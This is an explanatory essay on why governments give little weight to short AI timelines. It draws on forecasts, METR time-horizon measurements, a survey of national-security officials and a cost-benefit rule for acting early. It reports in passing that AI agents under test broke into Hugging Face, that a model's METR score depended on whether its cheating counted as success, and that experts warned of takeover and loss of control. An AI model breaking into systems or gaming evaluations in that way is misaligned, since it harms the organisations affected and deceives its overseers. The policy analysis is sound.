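# Why governments pay too little attention to short AI timelines, and why institutions resist rapid reorientation

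## Short AI timelines and the warnings governments have received

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline of about five years or less counts as short. For most of the field's history, timelines were decades long. By 2026, many forecasters and company heads, and at least one former government AI official, had timelines of years or, in a few cases, months, and were telling legislators and summit delegates so.

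Few governments have based their policy on the possibility of short AI timelines. This might be a serious failure or a sensible refusal to plan around other people's guesses. It is also unclear why some officials who hold short timelines themselves still leave policy much as it was.

In December 2021, before the systems now in use existed, several companies already said openly that they meant to build machines with general intelligence. Taken at their word, these private firms were working on something of military and political importance. Governments would have intervened if a firm had announced its own nuclear arsenal, but they treated the AI firms like any other promising technology business. This was not obviously a mistake at the time, since governments also rarely plan around companies' announcements of Mars colonies or cheap fusion power.

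### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Neither term has an agreed threshold, as NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes, so forecasters choose their own, and their predicted dates depend on that choice.

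The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the most demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In April and May 2026 the Institute surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events. It asked whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and if so when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

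People who quote the 2050 figure tend to omit its condition. Multiplying by the probability that the condition holds gives about a 20% chance of a very demanding kind of AGI within thirteen years (by 2039) and about 40% by 2050, even on this panel's forecasts. These estimates are rough because the figures are medians across many people, not one person's distribution.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander sets a lower bar, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives that a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and thinks it is as likely as not to be shorter than ten years. A labour ministry might therefore take his forecast to mean the mid-2040s and a defence ministry might take it to mean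 2034, and both interpretations would be more or less correct.

Several of the shortest forecasts concern an earlier milestone, the automation of AI research. If AI systems could fully design and train their successors, each generation might build the next without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. Someone could accept that figure and still not expect the Institute's version of AGI until well into the 2030s.

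### How far apart the forecasters are

Definitions explain only part of the spread. Forecasters also disagree about how AI will develop, and they revise their dates both earlier and later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI took over its own development during 2027 and became superintelligent later that year. At the end of December 2025 the group pushed its dates back by about three years and now expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own date as around 2030. Nine months later he gave senators a date of about 2028. The milestones do not match exactly, but an official following the group would have heard the date move later and then earlier within a year.

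Heads of AI companies tend to give short timelines, and they have products to sell and capital to raise. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only "a couple of years away", though *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also said he could be wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "country of geniuses in a data center". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) summarised Amodei's position that month as a 90% chance of reaching this within ten years, and quite possibly within a few.

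It is harder to attribute a commercial motive to Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, though he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government arrives within a year (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Like the other estimates here, this is a personal judgement.

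The Institute's panel answered in the spring, before most of what alarmed people in the second half of the year, but its forecasts were already rising modestly. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology matters, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Much of the argument for short timelines rests on one measurement, the "50% time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR paid skilled people to do a set of computer tasks and timed them. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. If *t* is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),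 where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, the human time at which its fitted chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take people between ninety minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a note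 on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The rate of growth impresses forecasters. The original paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of 160, about a working month, takes three and a third doublings, which would take 23 months at the old rate and 14 at the new one. The Institute's panel seems to have underestimated the pace. Its median forecast for the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its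 chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The newest horizon values are much less certain than the trend, and they cannot settle anyone's timeline. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, which is too few to measure the best models well, and METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The human times are also noisy, and in March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for the noise might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

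METR's most discussed finding of late 2026 came from eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. On 5 November, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up, with considerable uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* stresses that human researchers remained in control of the process. Outsiders cannot check the report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic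 co-founder, defended the redactions and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

### The warnings in order

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the best-known early warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no date. Its signers included Altman, Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize. Hinton also signed a later petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that called for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

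In 2026 the warnings began to include dates. Altman gave his in February, in New Delhi. The rest came in the autumn, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Four days later Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The essay's slogan, "pacing the frontier", was also the title of an open letter. The frontier means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

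Kokotajlo testified before the Senate at the end of the month. He asked for far more transparency from the AI companies and a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and said that reducing this share to, for example, 10% would slow them significantly.

Hinton warned Congress that legislators had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. In November, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk of one within six to eighteen months, as reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). By 19 November, Croxton (2026) had told readers of the defence publication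 Defense One, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Three days later, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported his statement, so at least one of the year's most prominent warnings relied on a result that might not hold up.

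Over these three and a half years, the warnings began to include dates, and more of them came from people close to the work. The people giving the warnings did not agree on what to ask for. Kokotajlo wanted the US government to intervene. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano wanted companies to slow down now and governments to coordinate, with shared safety standards. Amodei spoke first of all to his own industry. Wang asked governments for nothing, as the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out the same day.

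### Belief, priority, action

A warning can fail to affect policy in three ways: officials may not believe it, they may believe it but rank it below other issues, or they may rank it high and still do nothing.

After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now effectively disproved. Lovely reports this remark in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, along with a similar one from David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. Someone who holds that view would see little reason to plan for AGI in 2028.

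Some people say that the United States must not slow down because China would then reach superintelligence first. This argument has little force unless superintelligence is possible and near enough to race for, so people who make it sincerely have already accepted much of the forecast. They may also accept that superintelligence is dangerous, but they consider losing to China the greater danger.

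The clearest example so far of agreement without action comes from the companies. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that none of them had meaningfully done it. His test was whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. METR estimated that in October 2026, the month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's models were still improving at about double their earlier rate.

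Outsiders can't easily tell whether a ministry thinks AGI is a fantasy, worries more about China, or has a plan that has stalled, because its policy stays the same in all three cases.

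## How much government attention a short timeline justifies

A government pays too little attention to short timelines if they justify some measure that it has not taken. How often ministers mention AGI does not settle this, because a government could talk about AGI constantly and prepare for nothing. It could also be fairly well prepared without ever using the word.

### A rule for acting early

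Take a measure that helps only if powerful AI arrives soon. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives within some period, for example five years, and *L* the loss that would then be at stake. Let *r* be the share of that loss that only early action removes, and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting now pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 10%, *L* is $1,000 billion and *r* is 5%. The expected gain is 0.1 × $1,000 billion × 0.05 = $5 billion, so the measure is justified only if it costs less than that. A modest chance of a very large loss therefore justifies some spending but also limits it. A government that spent $50 billion on this measure would be overreacting, even with $1,000 billion at stake.

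Most of the public argument is about *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, someone who puts *p* at 50% gets a gain of 25, and someone who puts it at 2% gets a gain of 1. Forecasters do disagree by about that much, and the difference determines whether an expensive measure is worthwhile. Both people should still support a measure that costs 0.5.

*r* gets much less discussion, though it matters just as much. It excludes losses that a government could avert equally well later and losses that nobody can avert. *r* can even be negative, because some measures might backfire. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American research organisation RAND, gave two examples in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first might push China into a race. A moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let China or another country pull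 ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

Mitre and his co-author Joel Predd argued, without trying to estimate *p*, that AGI's consequences would be so large that the US government should take steps now, whether it comes in a few years, in a few decades or never. This is a good argument for cheap measures, such as tracking what current AI can do, which Mitre treats as the minimum. It is a weak argument for expensive ones, because anyone can make a measure pass by raising *L*, most easily by counting human extinction as the loss. Budgets are finite, so a government still has to rank measures by what each gains per unit of cost, and a huge *L* doesn't help it tell a good measure from a mediocre one against the same danger.

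### Waiting for a clearer warning

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait. Waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Whether a government can safely wait depends on lead time (the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect) and warning time (the time between conclusive evidence and the event itself).

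Suppose a clear warning comes 12 months before powerful AI. The government can wait for the warning before starting a measure that takes 6 months, but a measure that takes 24 months would then be ready a year too late. Suppose also that each measure would avert 5% of the loss, or 50, if it were ready in time. With *p* still at 10%, the expected net gains are as follows.

| Cost | Lead time | Start now | Wait for the warning |
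|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 24 months | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 months | −15 | 3 |
| 20 | 24 months | −15 | 0 |

If a measure costs 4, starting it now has an expected gain of 5 − 4 = 1. If the measure takes only 6 months, the government can wait and pay only if the warning comes, which gives an expected gain of 0.1 × (50 − 4) = 4.6. The difference of 3.6 is the option value of waiting, and it equals a 90% chance of saving 4. In the rule, *r* is zero for this measure because starting later would remove just as much risk. If the measure takes 24 months, *r* is 5% again and the government should start now.

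At a cost of 20, no measure is worth starting on a 10% chance. But if the government could cut the slow measure's lead time to less than a year, that measure would be worth 3, so the government should be willing to pay up to 3 to shorten it. It might do this by drafting the law, recruiting the inspectors or testing the equipment in advance. Most of what people call preparation is spending to shorten lead times.

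Christiano calls for a slowdown partly because preparation takes time, and he thinks there may be very little time left. As he and Wiblin present it, the slowdown should last until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. But slowing down is itself expensive, so his conclusion depends on his high *p* as well as his short warning time. Someone with a *p* of 2% could agree with him about these preparations and still want to make them without slowing down now.

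All this assumes that a clear warning comes and that officials recognise it. Plenty of alarming evidence appeared in 2026, but none of it settled the question. Even METR's report on Anthropic left room for doubt, since outsiders could not check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* assumes that policymakers will have to decide under uncertainty.

Let *q* be the chance that a clear warning comes in time. For the quick measure that costs 4, waiting is worth 4.6 × *q*, so it beats starting now only if *q* is above about 22%. For a similar measure that costs 1, *q* has to be above about 82%. A government should therefore start cheap measures now unless it is fairly sure of a warning, and hold back the expensive ones even if a warning is unlikely. If powerful AI arrives without a warning, the government will face it without the expensive measures. But with *p* at 10%, holding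 them back avoids paying for them in the nine cases out of ten where they would achieve nothing.

Warnings can also be false. The quick measure that costs 20 was worth 3 with a perfectly reliable warning. A 10% chance of spending that 20 on a false warning reduces its value to 1, and a 15% chance reduces it to zero. These figures don't include the effect on later warnings. Officials who mobilise for 2028 and see nothing happen will probably be slower to believe a warning about 2033.

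### Do governments already listen too much?

Some critics think policymakers overrate AGI. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) accused them of believing the industry's hype at the public's expense. His main evidence was a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

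The 76% figure concerns a method, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI in ten years by another route, particularly if AI helps to find it. The respondents also answered well before METR's findings of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better guide because its members were asked about dates. Their forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance of a demanding version of AGI by 2039, so Salvaggio's headline probably still held in 2026, at least for the experts on that panel. But a government can accept that AGI is probably not imminent and still have good reason to act, since the worked example requires a *p* of only 10%, and some measures are justified at 2%.

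Salvaggio also complained that nobody can plan around a term as vague as AGI. He traced how its definition changed during a 2025 conversation between the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's former special adviser on AI. It began as doing anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio said the final version could cover a calculator. He is right that a law or budget that took effect "when AGI arrives" would be unworkable, but governments can prepare without using the term. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller said that most of what he and David Frelinger recommend applies to any AI with similar capabilities, whatever people call it. A ministry can estimate *p* for something specific, such as AI that breaks into a well-defended network unaided.

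In March 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed *p* itself in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, where he saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He listed abilities that AI still lacked, including reliably applying an abstraction to unfamiliar cases and keeping track of individuals without making things up. He had given the same list in a 2001 book. Since no one had properly solved even one of these problems in a quarter of a century, he thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve them all in three years.

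His deadline runs to March 2028, so nobody can yet call him wrong. Some of his evidence is weaker now, in particular the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 and an older model's failures at multiplying 20-digit numbers. A bigger problem is that AI might do great harm without meeting his standard for AGI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need flawless arithmetic. If the loss at stake comes from systems short of AGI, *p* should not be the chance of AGI.

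Marcus also argued that policymakers were neglecting the possibility that AGI is not imminent. He named Buchanan and Elon Musk as people with influence in government who believed it was, and supposed that David Sacks was another. Sacks soon dismissed the idea, so Marcus's account did not describe the White House accurately for long. His advice to hedge is still good. Enormous data centres and export controls on chips make most sense if large language models lead to AGI, and he thought the United States should also fund research into other approaches in case they don't.

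Another objection is that talk of AGI directs attention to the wrong things. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI gave governments an excuse not to act while existing systems harmed their citizens. It said the US government had been the industry's chief enabler under both Biden and Trump. It also cited the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the hope of general advances in AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. That failure does not by itself show that the bet was bad, since at a *p* of 10% most early measures will turn out to have been unnecessary. But the programme was meant to develop the technology and would have done little to protect anyone from it.

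People with short timelines have made much the same complaint about enabling. Jack Clark's *Import AI 473* (September 2026) compared American strategy to spending everything on a faster engine for a car, with nothing left for seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an obvious interest in how governments respond to AI, so his agreement with AI Now is notable. If both are right, governments listen much more closely when told that AGI is coming and that they must win the race than when told to prepare for it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly argues that governments should take Anthropic's September warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

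In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Salvaggio argued that advocates who talk about existential risk persuade lawmakers better than sceptics do, partly because science fiction has prepared the audience. He accepted that anticipatory work matters, but wanted policymakers to work out which harms are most likely, and cited biased automated decisions as a harm with ample evidence. Likelihood alone is a poor guide, because it would rank a nuisance that is certain above a catastrophe that is only possible. The rule used here, which also counts the size of the loss and the share that early action would remove, still treats present harms fairly. If a harm is certain (*p* = 100%) and causes a loss of 10, early action that removes half the loss also yields a gain of 5. That harm deserves as much money as the AGI example, and a government would be wrong to neglect it for AGI.

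### The cost of acting too early

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against drastic interventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet, according to Derek Thompson's summary in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They argue that such interventions, designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They also think that trying to stop the technology from spreading is infeasible and likely to backfire.

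The simple rule leaves this kind of harm out, but it is easy to add. Let *B* be what the measure does for society if powerful AI does not arrive in the period, which may be good or bad. Acting now then pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *B* > *C*

A measure that costs 3 passed comfortably before, but if it would do 4 of damage in a world where AI stays normal, the left side falls to 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 and the measure fails. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to insist that what a measure does in an ordinary future matters a great deal, because *B* has a weight of 90% when *p* is 10%.

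*AI as Normal Technology* is less convincing if read as saying that short timelines deserve little attention. It describes the outcome it treats as the median and does not try to quantify probabilities. Someone can accept that median and still see a 10% chance of something far more dramatic. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she thinks the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology has.

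Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, rather than wait. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the kinds of measures they have in mind, including ones that help whatever course AI takes. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they wrote that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or end up having to take extraordinary actions that are more onerous and less effective. They blame the reluctance to invest so far on a rigid federal government and on how much easier it is to justify intervening in AI companies than in society at large.

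Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, shows that someone can expect superintelligence and still oppose early regulation. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but considered most current proposals for governing it premature. He worries about path dependency, since legislators rarely repeal a bad rule quickly. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether future systems will learn on the job by keeping very long records or by continually updating themselves, and a rule written for one might be useless or harmful for the other.

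This option-value argument works well against detailed technical rules, but less well against measures that a legislature can easily undo or that mainly produce information. Ball seems to agree, since he opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, but supports its milder successor, SB 53, which makes the largest developers more open about their safety practices. Waiting can also close off options. RAND (2026) argued in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* that the wait-and-see approach had failed to make society or its institutions more resilient to AI.

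### Measures useful under many timelines

A positive *B* can justify a measure that short timelines alone do not. A measure that costs 8 fails the simple rule, but if it also brings a benefit of 4 in an ordinary future, the left side becomes 5 + 3.6 = 8.6 and the measure passes. Much of the 2026 writing on AI strategy is about finding such measures, which people who disagree about timelines could all support.

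RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark summarised in September 2026, is the most ambitious attempt. It starts from seven possible American strategies. The United States could dominate AI development and suppress its rivals, build superintelligence jointly with others including China, or rely on voluntary commitments and a greater capacity to absorb accidents. It could accelerate and trust markets to produce safety, seek a verifiable global halt, or halt its own frontier work and use force if necessary to stop foreign programmes. If everything else fails, it could build hardened settlements so that some people survive with control over their lives.

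The best choice depends on five things that nobody knows:

- how close the danger is
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme

If danger is near, for instance, the United States should buy time and build defences, but if it is distant, the case for acceleration is stronger. The five questions have 32 possible sets of answers if each is treated as yes-or-no, so committing to one strategy now means betting on several answers at once. RAND would rather the government spend money on keeping its options open. It wants investment in AI safety, ways to monitor AI developers at home and abroad, and technology for verifying future agreements. It also wants regulators with real expertise, reformed security institutions, and "break-glass" plans for a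 crisis.

Keeping every option open is hard because preserving one can damage another. If the United States visibly builds the means to destroy foreign AI programmes, China may be less willing to develop AI jointly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to maximise long-term options, but they put avoiding disaster along the way ahead of winning the race. That order seems safer, since a war would leave very few options open.

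*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse (2025), considers whether governments could wait and leave the hard problems to superintelligent AI. It argues that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Future AI could help with some of these, but not with problems that arise before it is good enough or opportunities that close early. The comparison of lead time with warning time applies here too, with the arrival of helpful AI in place of the warning. The preparations the paper lists don't all justify the same spending, though. Better government decision-making is worth having in any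 future, while rules for dividing up space would do little good for decades without an intelligence explosion, so their value depends almost entirely on *p*.

In March 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee complained in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that many people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, but it was unclear what that meant. He was responding to the Klein interview, in which Buchanan had said that one could see powerful AI coming without having a 14-point plan for it. There are better answers now, but they are mostly lists of good things to do. Clark concludes from RAND's paper that the United States must spend a lot of money, but he names no sum. A finance ministry would want to know what each item costs, how long it takes, and what evidence would trigger it.

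A government can sort RAND's list fairly well using even rough guesses about cost and lead time. Verification technology and expert regulators take years to develop, so a government should start now, because if it waits for a clear warning it probably won't have them in time. Break-glass plans cost little to write and let a government use expensive emergency powers sooner, so it should write the plans now and leave the powers unused. Reforming every security institution would take years and cost far more. Short timelines alone may not justify those reforms, in which case the argument for them has to rest on their benefits if AI develops slowly.

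## Surveys of what officials believe

Disbelief that AGI could come soon would be enough to explain officials' inaction. The best evidence on what they believe is a survey of 111 people, most of whom work or have worked on national security in the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, reports that most respondents expected AGI by 2032. The respondents don't represent officials in general, but within this group disbelief does not explain inaction.

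### Who answered

IST wanted people with long experience in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity, military planning and diplomacy. It approached people in its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample was not random. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview. They answered more than 70 questions and could claim $150. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and two of its staff co-wrote the report.

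Of the 111, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Almost half of those had worked at the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that her organisation had previously found such people very difficult to reach. The 87% includes former officials, though, who no longer have to act on what they believe.

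These people also knew far more about AI than most officials do. Some 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. IST accepts that people who think AI is important were probably more likely to take part. About 89 of the 111 respondents (80%) expected AGI by 2035. If all 239 people who did not complete the survey expected it later or never, the share among everyone invited would be about 25%. The true share is presumably between those figures, and even the people invited were mostly contacts of an organisation that works on AI risk.

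The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the petition for a halt to superintelligence, supported the survey. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the results should be a wake-up call for policymakers in the survey's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but a funder can still influence which questions get asked. The answers are more reassuring than IST's policy, because they are not what campaigners for a halt would have wanted. Only 12% of respondents wanted to prioritise safety strongly over speed, and a majority put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

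### Forecasts of AGI and of catastrophe

IST defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (for artificial superintelligence) as significantly surpassing people in every domain. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each. For AGI, the median 50% answer was 2032, and some 63% of respondents gave that year or earlier. The median year for the move from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen.

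A median of 2032 is six years away, slightly beyond the five-year cutoff for short timelines. It is much earlier than the 2050 date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered in the same spring. Definitions probably explain part of the difference. The panel's definition of AGI included a price limit and a list of conditions, whereas IST's one-line definition left respondents freer to imagine something easier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they use two comparisons that favor early dates: the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are early, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone.

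Someone whose 50% year is 2032 puts *p* at 50% over six years, five times the 10% in the worked example on early action. Most respondents therefore assign probabilities more than high enough to justify cheap preparations and many expensive ones.

They agreed less about the danger. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. IST's press release mistakes the median estimate for a share of respondents, saying that 33% of them expected a loss of control. Mauro records that the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median of 33% does not support.

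IST also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% put the chance at 10% or more, while most gave lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%. It is odd to give a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and only a few per cent to a catastrophe within twenty-four. Perhaps respondents thought that AI could escape control without killing many people. Or perhaps some of them counted an AI agent that briefly evades its restrictions as "outside human control", which would make the 33% much less alarming than it looks.

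The most quoted result compares the risk people expect with the risk they would accept. IST asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group (35%) said less than 1%, another 26% said 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Only 56 people gave a definite answer both to this and to the question about catastrophe:

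| Estimated risk, compared with the most they would accept | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

IST adds the first two rows and reports that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The press release opens with "a majority of national security experts", but this majority is 34 people out of 111, and only 25 of them clearly thought AI more dangerous than society should accept. Their view is still notable, given their careers.

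### Readiness to act

Respondents had little confidence that the government could respond in time. When IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Only 28% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions were even somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits. Nobody was highly confident, and almost half said the outcome would depend entirely on how the system had been set up. Almost none of those who answered the questions on nuclear weapons thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

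Opinion was evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident, 5% very confident and 39% sceptical. Several respondents wrote that the government had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision, so even a clear warning might not help. Others complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government depended on AI companies to tell it what their products could do, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

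In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, conclude that national security practitioners already judge AI largely correctly, but that this has not been enough to make their institutions act. They call this gap between judgement and action "the finding underneath all other findings". If they are right, the obstacle must be either priorities or the way government works.

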